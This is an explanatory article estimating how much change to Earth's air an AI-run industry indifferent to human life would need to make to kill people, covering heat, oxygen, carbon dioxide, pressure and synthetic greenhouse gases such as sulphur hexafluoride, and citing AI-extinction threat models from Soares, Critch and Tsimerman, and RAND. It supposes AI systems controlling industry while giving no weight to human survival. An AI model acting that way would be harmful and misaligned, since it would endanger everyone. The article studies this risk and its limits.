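# How Industry Indifferent to Life Could Make Earth's Air Unlivable

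## The air people need and why machines might change it

Earth's atmosphere is roughly four-fifths nitrogen and one-fifth oxygen. It supplies people with oxygen, keeps the surface warm enough for liquid water and absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. People and their crops can tolerate only a limited range of temperatures, gas concentrations and pressures. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that an industry run by machines could push the air outside that range if it grew large enough. The damage would be a side effect that nobody need intend, like the loss of a marsh when a port is built.

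Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he argued that most goals are easier to reach in a transformed world, and that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable" because humans need a very narrow range of conditions on this planet. When the host asked whether that included remote people in the Amazon or near the North Pole, Soares said it did. His answer is plausible partly because winds spread a long-lived gas through both hemispheres within a year or two, so living far from its source gives no lasting protection.

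In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a slower, more commercial version in which robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than farming it. Pollution that is toxic to people rises in some regions, which is "of no consequence to machines", and most people starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as one plausible path and do not estimate its likelihood. Bad air plays only a small part in the scenario, and the loss of farmland causes most of the deaths.

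The remark about "most transformations" is hard to test because nobody has a list of the possible transformations of the Earth or a way to count the share that people would survive. Existing industry has already raised the air's carbon dioxide by half, and the human population grew over the same period. It is easier to check how far each property of the air would have to change to kill people, and how much industry that change would take. Even where people can tolerate only a narrow range of concentrations of a gas, moving the air outside that range may require adding or removing an enormous mass of it.

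The argument also requires that machines can run in air that people cannot survive in. An industry is indifferent if those who control it, whether people or AI systems, neither want people dead nor give any weight to keeping them alive. Such an industry would have little reason to keep the air as it is, because electronics do not need oxygen. Ordinary industrial chips work from about −40 to 85 °C. Oxygen and moisture are mostly a problem for machinery, since together they rust steel, and chip factories already fill sensitive equipment with pure nitrogen to keep both out. Machines do have to shed heat, which is harder on a hotter planet, so an indifferent industry could still have a reason to limit warming. Whether that, or anything else, would lead machines to spare people is disputed.

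### What the air weighs

Air pressure at the ground comes from the weight of the air above it, so the mass of the atmosphere can be calculated from the average surface pressure. Trenberth and Smith, in *The Mass of the Atmosphere*, did this with weather records from 1979 to 2001. They found a mean surface pressure of 985.5 hectopascals (hPa) and a total mass of 5.148 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg. The mean pressure is a little below the sea-level figure of 1,013 hPa because much of the land is above sea level. Water vapour, which they calculated separately using humidity, makes up 1.27 × 10<sup>16</sup> kg of the total mass. The result is very secure, since even their largest correction to earlier estimates changed the pressure by less than a tenth of a percent. That correction came from better maps, which put the average height of the Earth's surface 5.5 metres lower.

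*Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) projects an average carbon dioxide concentration of 427.7 parts per million (ppm) for 2026, compared with about 278 ppm in 1750. Readings from single stations vary with the season. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the monthly mean peaked at 432.0 ppm in May (UC San Diego, *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*, 2026) and had dropped to 429.1 ppm by July (NOAA, *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, 2026). None of these differences matters for questions about lethal air.

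Ozone is scarcer still. Scientists measure all the ozone above a point on the ground, called the ozone column, in Dobson units. At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick. The world average is about 300 units, or three millimetres. Combining these figures with the proportions of gases in dry air gives the following stocks.

| Component | Total mass (kg) | Mass above each square metre |
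|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 3.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 7.6 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 1.19 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.3 tonnes |
| Argon | 6.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 130 kg |
| Water vapour | 1.27 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 25 kg |
| Carbon dioxide | 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.5 kg |
| Ozone | 3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6 grams |
| All air | 5.15 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 10.1 tonnes |

The right-hand column matters most. To use up the oxygen, an industry would have to consume more than two tonnes of it for every square metre of Earth's surface. The ozone over the same area weighs about as much as a sheet of paper.

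### Heat

A resting human body produces about 100 watts of heat and has to shed all of it. In hot weather it loses most of this heat through sweat, which cools the skin as it evaporates but evaporates poorly in humid air. Researchers therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that a surface can reach by evaporation. They can measure it by wrapping a thermometer's bulb in wet cloth and exposing it to a good draught of air. The wet-bulb temperature is far below the ordinary air temperature in dry air and equal to it at 100% humidity.

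Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, proposed a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as the most that people can stand for long. They derived this limit from physics and did not test it on people. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin must be cooler, at about 35 °C or less, for heat to flow outward. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet the object is and however hard the wind blows. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the body therefore stores the heat it produces, warming the skin and then the core. When the skin reaches 37–38 °C, the core is at 42–43 °C, which kills even fit people accustomed to heat.

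This limit is generous because it applies, as the two point out, to a person who is naked, drenched and resting in the shade in gale-force wind. Wet-bulb temperatures in their weather data never passed 31 °C anywhere. In their climate model, the yearly peaks rose by about 0.75 °C for each degree of average global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. From this they estimated that 7 °C of global warming would push a few small regions past the limit, and that 11–12 °C would push the places where most people now live past it. At roughly 10 °C of warming, even Siberia would have worse heat stress than the tropics have today.

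*Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) reported the first laboratory test of the 35 °C limit a decade later. Volunteers pedaled in a climate chamber at an effort comparable to everyday activity. Every five minutes the researchers slightly raised either the humidity or the temperature, while a sensor that each volunteer had swallowed transmitted their core temperature. Core temperatures held steady at first, then began to climb at 30–31 °C wet-bulb in humid heat and at only 25–28 °C in dry heat. Nobody reached 35 °C before this happened. Skin temperatures, which rose above the 35 °C that Sherwood and Huber had taken as the ceiling, explain much of the gap. In the hot, dry trials the air also heated the skin faster than sweat could cool it.

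These figures mark the point where the body starts to gain heat faster than it can shed it, which may be far below the temperature that kills. The trial's conditions also shifted the figures in different directions. The chamber had little air movement, which hampers sweating, but it also had no sunshine, which would have added heat. The volunteers came from a part of Pennsylvania with mild summers.

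Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, measured how fast core temperature rises near the turning point. They first used the same kind of stepped test on 12 volunteers and found a turning point of about 32.3 °C wet-bulb. Then they brought each volunteer back for two sessions of up to nine hours, one just above that point and one just below it. The upper session, which the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* gives as 42 °C at 57% humidity, came to about 33.7 °C wet-bulb. Core temperature rose throughout, on course to reach 40.2 °C, a level associated with heat stroke, within 10 hours. In the lower session, at about 30.9 °C wet-bulb, it also rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. This rise suggests that the stepped test slightly overstates the heat a body can tolerate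 indefinitely.

Other groups have used models of the body, and they agree that no single wet-bulb temperature can serve as the limit. In *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) estimated which conditions would keep core body temperature below about 38 °C during six hours of minimal activity. Their air temperature limits range from 34 °C at 95% humidity to 50 °C at 5%, equivalent to wet-bulb temperatures of about 33 °C and 21 °C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* gives modelled survival limits of about 26–34 °C wet-bulb for young adults and 22–34 °C for old ones.

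Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied a model of this type to six real heatwaves, including Phoenix in 2023 and Mecca and Bangkok in 2024. ANU's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) reports that all six passed thresholds that the model treats as non-survivable for older people in direct sun, although the highest wet-bulb readings ranged only from 24.3 °C in Phoenix to 30.9 °C in Larkana, Pakistan. "Non-survivable" here describes the exposure, and most older people in those cities lived because they had shade, water or cooling.

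So the later work lowers the estimated temperature at which large numbers of people begin to die, perhaps by several degrees. It matters less to whether heat could kill nearly everyone. A wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C remains a reasonable marker for that, since above it a healthy adult resting in the shade can survive only hours without artificial cooling. To kill nearly everyone, the heat would have to pass that mark in cool places as well as hot ones.

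### Oxygen

Breathing depends on the partial pressure of oxygen, the part of the total air pressure that oxygen contributes. At sea level, it is about 212 hPa. Air is 21% oxygen both at sea level and on top of Mount Everest, but the air pressure on Everest is so much lower that most people taken there suddenly would pass out within minutes.

La Rinconada, a gold-mining town in Peru, gives a rough indication of the lowest oxygen level at which a population can live. It stands at about 5,100 metres and is the highest permanent settlement of any size. Tens of thousands of people live there at an oxygen partial pressure of roughly 115 hPa, a little over half the sea-level value. Many of them develop chronic mountain sickness, in which the body makes so many red cells that the blood thickens. On the summit of Everest, where the partial pressure is about a third of that at sea level, a small number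 of very fit climbers have spent a short time without bottled oxygen after weeks of acclimatisation.

For people on the coast, oxygen would have to fall by about 45%, a loss of some 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> kg, before the air was as poor as La Rinconada's. A smaller loss would still empty the high plateaus of the Andes and Tibet, whose inhabitants already live near the limit of what people can tolerate, and it would hurt people with heart or lung disease everywhere. Bodies take weeks to adjust to thin air, so a decline spread over decades would give them enough time.

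### Carbon dioxide

Too much carbon dioxide kills even when there is plenty of oxygen. The body constantly makes the gas and exhales it through the lungs, where it normally makes up about 5% of the air. As the concentration in inhaled air approaches 5%, the gas no longer leaves the blood easily. Breathing quickens to compensate, the blood becomes more acidic, and eventually the gas acts as an anaesthetic.

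Toxicologists know the effects of high carbon dioxide concentrations from short exposures of volunteers and from accidents. At around 100,000 ppm, or 10%, people lose consciousness within minutes, and at two or three times that level they collapse almost at once and die unless someone gets them out. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos in Cameroon flowed down the surrounding valleys at night and killed about 1,700 people. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health classes 40,000 ppm as immediately dangerous to life or health. The legal limit for an eight-hour workday in the US is 5,000 ppm.

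The evidence is thinner at lower concentrations of carbon dioxide. Submarine crews live and work for months at a few thousand ppm. Some experiments at 1,000 to 2,500 ppm, levels common in stuffy meeting rooms, found that people made worse decisions, but others found no effect. All of this evidence comes from healthy adults who later returned to ordinary air. Nobody has raised children at 5,000 ppm, and the safe limit for a lifetime could be well below the limit for a working day.

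An industry would have to add about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> kg of carbon dioxide, more than 90 times the amount in the air now, to bring the whole atmosphere to 40,000 ppm. The gas would heat the planet severely long before it poisoned anyone.

### Pressure

Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. At about 63 hPa, some 6% of sea-level pressure, it boils at body temperature, 37 °C. Flight surgeons call this pressure the Armstrong limit, after Harry Armstrong of the US Air Force, and in the present atmosphere it occurs about 19 km up. Below it, saliva, tears and the moisture in the lungs begin to boil. Blood boils less readily because the vessels keep it under pressure. In 1966 a NASA technician's suit lost pressure in a vacuum chamber, and he fainted within about 15 seconds. He recovered, and said the last thing he remembered was the saliva bubbling on his tongue.

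If the ordinary air thinned gradually, however, people breathing it would die from lack of oxygen before the pressure fell to the Armstrong limit. At a little over half of today's pressure, the coast would be as short of oxygen as La Rinconada is now, and at a third, as short as the summit of Everest. With pure oxygen from a mask, people can survive down to somewhat under a fifth of sea-level pressure. Below that, they need a pressure suit or a sealed cabin.

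### Death by way of the harvest

These limits concern the body, but changes to the air can also kill people by stopping their food from growing. For several changes, this is the more serious threat. A person could breathe air without carbon dioxide for a lifetime and not notice, but plants build themselves out of the gas, so farming would end within a season. Smoke high in the atmosphere can shorten the growing season even if nobody breathes it. A thinner ozone layer would lead to burned skin and damaged eyes, and people could protect themselves with hats and goggles, but they couldn't shield fields of wheat this way.

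The two routes also differ in speed and in what protects against them. Bad air kills a person in minutes and extreme heat in hours or days, but a sealed room with its own cooling and oxygen keeps both out for as long as the power lasts. Hunger takes weeks to kill once the food is gone, and the world's grain stocks would last some months, so people would have time to respond, but a sealed room would not protect the harvest. Sherwood and Huber made a similar point about heat: air conditioning might save people who could afford it, but not most of their livestock or the rest of the living world, and a power cut would become life-threatening. Anyone estimating how much change is lethal therefore has to specify which people they mean and whether those people still have food.

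### A yardstick for industry

How long any of these changes would take depends on the size of the industry. To make the cases comparable, each is worked out for a reference industry that uses 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at 1.8 × 10<sup>5</sup> terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. The reference industry therefore uses about 1,000 times as much energy as the world does today, a difference of about ten doublings. The figure is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has forecast that growth would stop there.

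Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whatever work it does on the way. Balbi and Lingam accordingly treat waste heat as roughly equal to energy use. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, the reference industry would give off

2 × 10<sup>16</sup> W ÷ 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> m² ≈ 39 W/m².

Today's figure, by the same method, is 0.04 W/m². The greenhouse gases that people have added so far trap about 2.7 W/m². The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, so the reference industry's 39 W/m² would be about a sixth of the heat the Sun now supplies. How much of that would be extra heat depends on the energy source. Fusion or fission would add all of it. Solar panels on the ground would add less, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the surface anyway.

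The reference industry would use 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules a year, or about 120 kilojoules for every kilogram of air on the planet. That is roughly enough energy to lift the entire atmosphere by 12 kilometres.

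## Greenhouse gases released on an industrial scale

Industry already adds greenhouse gases to the air, so this danger is better measured than any other in the argument. The Earth's temperature stays steady only while the planet emits as much energy to space as infrared radiation as it absorbs from sunlight. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared on its way up and re-emit it in all directions, so the radiation that escapes comes mostly from cold air several kilometres above the ground. Adding more gas raises the height from which radiation can escape. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet absorbs more energy than it loses and warms until the two match again.

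Climate scientists call the initial imbalance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, the usual formula is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C<sub>0</sub>) W/m²,

where C<sub>0</sub> is the starting concentration, C is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. The rise from 278 ppm in 1750 to about 428 ppm today comes to 2.3 W/m². Wordsworth and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy of the 5.35 at around 10%. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same 3.7 W/m², whether it starts from 300 ppm or 3,000.

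*Radiative forcing at high concentrations of well-mixed greenhouse gases* (Byrne and Goldblatt, 2014) explains why forcing comes to depend on the logarithm of a gas's concentration. While a gas is scarce, each added molecule has its full effect, so forcing rises in proportion to concentration. As the gas builds up, it absorbs nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, and further molecules matter only at the edges of those bands. Forcing then grows with the square root of the concentration, and later with its logarithm. Carbon dioxide has long been in the logarithmic stage.

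The formula was fitted to concentrations of up to 1,000 ppm, but an industry might add far more gas than people ever have. Byrne and Goldblatt calculated the absorption almost wavelength by wavelength up to 50,000 ppm and found that the old formula underestimates the forcing above 1,000 ppm. At 50,000 ppm, or 5% of the air, it gives 28 W/m², while their calculation gives 38.1. Their replacement, 5.32 × ln(C/C<sub>0</sub>) + 0.39 × [ln(C/C<sub>0</sub>)]², corrects this. Etminan, Myhre and colleagues (2016), in *Radiative forcing of carbon dioxide*, also found 9% more forcing at high concentrations than earlier formulas gave.

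### From forcing to degrees

How much the planet warms for a given forcing is less certain. The standard measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, considers 2.5–4 °C likely, as *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) notes. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) derives a value near 3 °C from the present state of the climate, without using the record of past warming. An American report from 1979 also put it near 3 °C.

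Some estimates fall well outside the middle of this range. The blogger justdean, in *Climate Sensitivity*, compares two based on the same evidence, the difference between the last ice age and the warm period since. James Hansen and colleagues got 4.8 ± 1.2 °C. Cooper and colleagues, who accounted for how the cooling varied by region, got 2.1–4.1 °C. Myhre, in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, argues that the trend in the Earth's energy imbalance measured by satellites may rule out some of the models that warm least.

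If each doubling of CO₂ warms the planet by 3 °C, each watt per square metre of forcing eventually warms it by about 0.8 °C. The table applies this to Byrne and Goldblatt's formula. The last column shows how much carbon would have to be added to today's air and stay there. It assumes 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon per ppm, based on *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), which equates 7.9 billion tonnes with 3.73 ppm.

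| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Forcing since 1750 (W/m²) | Eventual warming since 1750 (°C) | Carbon added to today's air (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 10 | 3,300 |
| 2,800 | 14 | 12 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 19 | 15 | 9,700 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 19 | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 36 | 29 | 84,000 |

The warming figures get less reliable further down the table. Byrne and Goldblatt warn that warming stops being proportional to forcing when the climate changes this much. Their forcings are also slightly too high, by about 7.5% at eight times the pre-industrial concentration, because they leave out the cooling of the upper atmosphere. On the other hand, the climate in many models becomes more sensitive as it warms, which would raise the true warming.

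### Burning all the coal, oil and gas

*Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects that fossil sources will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, or about 11.8 billion tonnes of carbon. Over the past decade, land and ocean have absorbed 49% of what people emitted.

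Nobody knows exactly how much fossil carbon is in the ground, partly because estimates depend on how thin or deep a coal seam can be and still count as minable. Fuel that companies could extract profitably today holds between 1,000 and 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Estimates for all the fuel that might ever be extracted range from about 5,000 to more than 10,000 billion tonnes, most of it in coal.

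If industry burned 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon and half of it stayed in the air, the carbon dioxide concentration would reach about 1,600 ppm and the planet would eventually warm by about 8 °C. The share left in the air would probably be higher, because seawater absorbs carbon dioxide less readily as it becomes more acidic. At 70%, the concentration would pass 2,000 ppm and the warming would approach 10 °C. Burning 10,000 billion tonnes, with 70% again staying in the air, would give 3,700 ppm and about 13 °C.

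By Sherwood and Huber's estimates, the harm from burning all the fossil fuel would range from a catastrophe for the hottest countries to a catastrophe for most of humanity. Few studies examine warming this large. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the question of whether climate change could end in human extinction "dangerously underexplored".

At today's rate, burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would take nearly 500 years. An industry that burned ten times as much fuel would do it in under 50. The reference industry, with 1,000 times today's energy use and the same mix of fuels, would take about six months, so it would need sunlight or nuclear power long before it reached its full size. The risk from fossil carbon is therefore greatest while automated industry is still perhaps ten to fifty times as large as today's. After that, the fuel is gone or no longer worth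 digging up.

### Where it would stay cool

Even after 12 °C of global warming, a person could survive outdoors in some places, such as high mountains. Air cools as it rises and expands, but in very hot, humid air, condensing water releases heat that offsets much of this cooling, so the wet-bulb temperature drops by only 3 or 4 °C per kilometre. At Sherwood and Huber's rate of 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, 12 °C of warming would raise the peak wet-bulb temperature in the worst lowlands from 31 °C now to about 40 °C. The peak would be near 35 °C at 1,500 metres and near 30 °C at 3,000 metres. Roughly 80 million people already live above 2,500 metres.

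The polar regions start out colder than the tropics but warm faster, partly because melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water. In an experiment that Byrne and Goldblatt cite, Hansen and colleagues added 8 W/m² of heating to a climate model. The temperature rose by 4.4 °C when they applied the heating poleward of 30° latitude and by 2.4 °C when they applied it nearer the equator. The faster polar warming would narrow the temperature gap without closing it. Siberia might end up with somewhat worse heat than today's tropics, where billions of people live. Antarctica would stay cool for longer than Siberia, because its ice is kilometres thick and would take at least centuries to melt.

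A region cool enough for people to survive the summer may not grow enough food for a large population. Much of the far north has thin, acid or waterlogged soil, and polar winters are dark however warm they are. High valleys are steep and have little room. Such a refuge might support millions or tens of millions of people, while the other eight billion had nowhere to go. Anyone arguing that warming would kill everyone still has to explain how it would kill the people in the refuge.

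By the same arithmetic, the peak wet-bulb temperature at 3,000 metres in the tropics reaches 35 °C only after about 19 °C of global warming. Causing that much warming with carbon dioxide would take a concentration of 10,000 ppm, which requires about 20,000 billion tonnes of carbon to stay in the air. Even generous estimates of the carbon in fossil fuels are lower than that.

### Carbon dioxide as a poison

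Enough carbon dioxide would poison people in the mountains and at the poles as well, since the gas spreads everywhere. At 40,000 ppm, the level a US workplace safety agency classes as immediately dangerous, the air would hold about 85,000 billion tonnes of carbon, almost all of it new. The increase is 8 to 17 times what burning fossil fuels containing 5,000 to 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon would add, even if land and sea absorbed none of it.

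Lower levels might do slower harm, but reaching even 5,000 ppm, the American limit for a working day, would require 9,700 billion tonnes more carbon in the air. Fossil fuel could supply this only if the highest estimates of the resource were right, industry burned nearly all of it, and little of the carbon dissolved in the sea.

Rock holds far more carbon. Limestone and similar rocks contain roughly 60 million billion tonnes, and organic matter scattered through shale and other sediments contains perhaps another 15 million billion, though little of this organic matter is rich enough to count as fuel. Limestone releases carbon dioxide when a kiln heats it to around 900 °C, as happens in every cement works, and 100 tonnes of pure limestone yield 44 tonnes of the gas. Raising the atmosphere to 4% carbon dioxide this way would take about 700,000 billion tonnes of limestone, enough to cover Australia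 more than 30 metres deep.

The energy needed is large but within the reference industry's reach. Splitting limestone takes at least 178 kilojoules for every 44 grams of carbon dioxide released, or 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules in all, which equals two years of the industry's entire energy use. Nobody would run an industry for that purpose unless they wanted the carbon dioxide, but it could also build up more slowly as a by-product of making cement. Cement works now release about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the limestone itself. If cement production grew a thousandfold along with everything else, the air would reach 4% carbon dioxide after about 190 years, provided that all the gas stayed in the air.

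Much of this carbon dioxide would not stay in the air. The sea would absorb some, and so would the lime and concrete, which slowly turn back into carbonate. An industry could also capture the gas at the kiln if it had a use for it, and machines that build mostly in metal, glass and silicon may need little cement. Two centuries is therefore close to the shortest time in which neglect could poison the air at this scale.

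Dangerous heat would arrive long before carbon dioxide reached poisonous levels. The planet would pass 12 °C of warming at 2,800 ppm, when the air would still be safe to breathe for a working day. At 4%, carbon dioxide would trap about 36 W/m², nearly as much as the reference industry would give off in waste heat. Poisoning would become the main threat only if something else kept the planet cool. This could happen if the machines' owners shaded the Earth to protect their equipment from the heat. They could then let carbon dioxide rise without being affected, but people would still be harmed. Survivors would need sealed rooms and a supply of chemicals or power to scrub the air.

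### Synthetic gases

A far smaller mass of gas can do the warming if the gas is strong enough. Several compounds of fluorine absorb infrared at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide let through. *Updated Global Warming Potentials and Radiative Efficiencies of Halocarbons* (Hodnebrog, Aamaas and colleagues, 2020) points out that they are also so rare that every molecule still has its full effect. *Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (2024) examines whether astronomers could detect a group of these gases, including sulphur hexafluoride, nitrogen trifluoride and several compounds of carbon and fluorine, on a planet that somebody had warmed deliberately. Molecule for molecule, their forcing is orders of magnitude greater than that of carbon dioxide. They hardly react with anything, are barely toxic and last a very long time, which is why engineers have proposed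 them for heating Mars and why they are worrying on Earth.

Typical lifetimes range from about 2,000 to 50,000 years. Sulphur hexafluoride, which utilities use to suppress sparks in electrical equipment, can stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. Its global warming potential, the heat it traps over a set period relative to an equal mass of carbon dioxide, is more than 24,000, according to The Straits Times' *Greenhouse gases hit record highs, further rise expected with El Nino* (2026).

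The air now contains very little sulphur hexafluoride. NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Sulfur Hexafluoride (SF6)* gives a global average of 12.44 parts per trillion in November 2025 and an increase of 0.41 parts per trillion during 2024. Almost none of the gas breaks down in a year, so the increase equals the year's emissions. A molecule of sulphur hexafluoride weighs about five times as much as an average molecule of air, so one part per trillion of the atmosphere comes to about 26,000 tonnes. The world therefore emits about 10,600 tonnes a year, and the air holds about 320,000 tonnes.

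Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, tested the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to new places, including the poles. The arithmetic above supports this. But he also writes that "a few hundred megatons" of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would heat the Earth until no environment could support people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, as calling this "a true extinction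 threat", though it was unclear to the three how AI would be instrumental in it.

Vermeer's article names neither the gas nor the temperature behind the estimate. Sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest and best measured of these gases, offers a way to check it. One part per billion weighs about 26 megatonnes and adds about 0.57 W/m². A release of 300 megatonnes would bring the concentration to nearly 12 parts per billion, and if the forcing kept rising in proportion it would add

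300 ÷ 26 × 0.57 ≈ 6.6 W/m².

If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, that means about 5 °C of warming on top of what existing greenhouse gases will cause, or about 9 °C if each doubling warms it by 5 °C. Even these figures are probably too high, because sulphur hexafluoride absorbs mainly in one narrow band. At a thousand times today's concentration, the middle of that band would already be close to opaque, so each further tonne would add less warming.

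Global warming potentials give a similar result. Tonne for tonne, the gas has 24,000 times the effect of carbon dioxide, so 300 megatonnes equal about 7,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or some 170 years of emissions at today's rate. That would be a worse disaster than anyone alive has seen, and it could make parts of the tropics deadly in summer. The warming would still fall well short of the 19 °C or so that would bring lethal heat to high valleys, and further short of what would make Antarctica too hot.

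RAND's estimate therefore looks several times too low, at least for this gas. RAND may have assumed a stronger gas, a more sensitive climate or a large release of natural carbon from soils and permafrost as the planet warmed. It may also have used a different but reasonable definition, counting the collapse of farming as the end of a habitable environment. Even the corrected amount, a few thousand megatonnes, is a very small part of what the reference industry could produce, so the correction matters less than it might seem. Comparable damage from carbon dioxide would take tens of trillions of tonnes.

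If emissions of sulphur hexafluoride grew a thousandfold along with energy use, ordinary leaks would put 300 megatonnes into the air in about 28 years, although Vermeer says that no such release could happen by accident. The World Meteorological Organization has already raised concern about the gas because electrical networks are growing. But machines could use other insulators, and a company would have a reason to fix leaks of an expensive gas even if it cared only about the expense. Leaks per unit of electricity could therefore fall a great deal as the industry grew.

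### How the oceans slow the warming

All of these temperatures would take time to reach. Byrne and Goldblatt note that the upper atmosphere adjusts to a new forcing within months, while the lower atmosphere takes decades because it is tightly coupled to the ocean. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) therefore treats equilibrium sensitivity as a measure for periods of centuries or more.

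The top 100 metres of the sea, which wind and waves stir fairly well, give a rough idea of how fast warming would begin. Heating a column of seawater that deep and one metre square by 1 °C takes about 4.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules. The oceans cover 71% of the planet, so the average over the whole surface is 2.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules per square metre. Each watt per square metre of forcing supplies 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> joules per square metre a year, which would warm this layer by about 0.11 °C in the first year if all the heat went into it.

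The 6.6 W/m² trapped by 300 megatonnes of sulphur hexafluoride would warm the surface by roughly 0.7 °C in the first year, more than twenty times the present rate of global warming. Warming would soon slow, because a warmer surface radiates more heat to space and currents carry some of the remaining heat into the deep ocean. The ocean averages 3,700 metres deep and takes many centuries to warm through. Perhaps three of the eventual five degrees would appear within a few decades, and the rest over hundreds of years. The 36 W/m² trapped by 4% carbon dioxide would initially warm the surface by about 4 °C a year, and the ocean would offer little protection.

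The delay in warming gives people time to move, build and plant elsewhere, and perhaps to stop whoever is releasing the gas. But they may also underestimate the danger, because temperatures take time to respond to gas already in the air. With carbon dioxide, stopping emissions would at least let the concentration fall as the sea absorbed more. A gas that lasts thousands of years would keep warming the deep ocean and melting the polar ice for as long as anyone could plan for, unless people found a way to filter a few parts per billion out of the whole atmosphere or to block some sunlight.

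### The end of the Permian

Something close to the larger carbon releases happened about 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period. During huge eruptions in Siberia, magma pushed through coal, limestone and rock rich in organic matter, and baked carbon out of them. Estimates of the carbon released range from several thousand billion tonnes to more than 100,000 billion. In one reconstruction, carbon dioxide rose from a little over 400 ppm to about 2,500 ppm. For that rise, Byrne and Goldblatt's formula gives about 9 °C of warming with a sensitivity of 3 °C, and chemical traces in fossils suggest that tropical seas warmed by about 10 °C. Roughly 80–90% of marine species died out, along with most species of large land animals.

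Heat was only one cause of the extinction, because the seas also lost oxygen and turned more acidic. Still, the pattern on land fits the expectation that cooler regions would serve as refuges. Fossils of four-legged animals become scarce near the equator in the hottest period after the extinction, and many of the survivors lived at high latitudes. The Earth remained inhabited after ten degrees of warming, though it was badly damaged.

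The Permian warming was much slower than any warming an industry would cause. It took thousands to tens of thousands of years, and most estimates put the average release of carbon below today's 11.8 billion tonnes a year. A few hundred megatonnes of a strong synthetic gas, released over a decade, would warm the surface hundreds of times faster. Forests, soils, and the fish and insects that depend on particular temperatures cannot shift toward the poles at that pace. People can, since a ship crosses from the tropics to the Arctic in weeks, but the land there would not yet be able to feed them.

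## Waste heat and the runaway growth of water vapour

An industry that released no gas or smoke would still warm the planet, because most of the energy it used would become heat. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, and a chip turns its electricity into heat almost at once. The energy stored in a new building or a refined metal is small compared with the energy used to make it. The heat remains until the Earth radiates it to space. Waste heat is no longer produced once the machines stop, unlike the warming from a long-lived greenhouse gas, which keeps trapping heat for centuries after its release.

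Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of their heat is new to the Earth's surface. A satellite also adds new heat if it collects sunlight that would have missed the Earth and beams it down as microwaves. Fuel would not limit fusion for a very long time. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that seawater's deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could yield 1.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> joules. That would run the reference industry for 25 million years.

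Solar panels on the ground mainly add heat by being darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam express this as

added heat = P × (A − A<sub>s</sub>)/(1 − A<sub>s</sub>),

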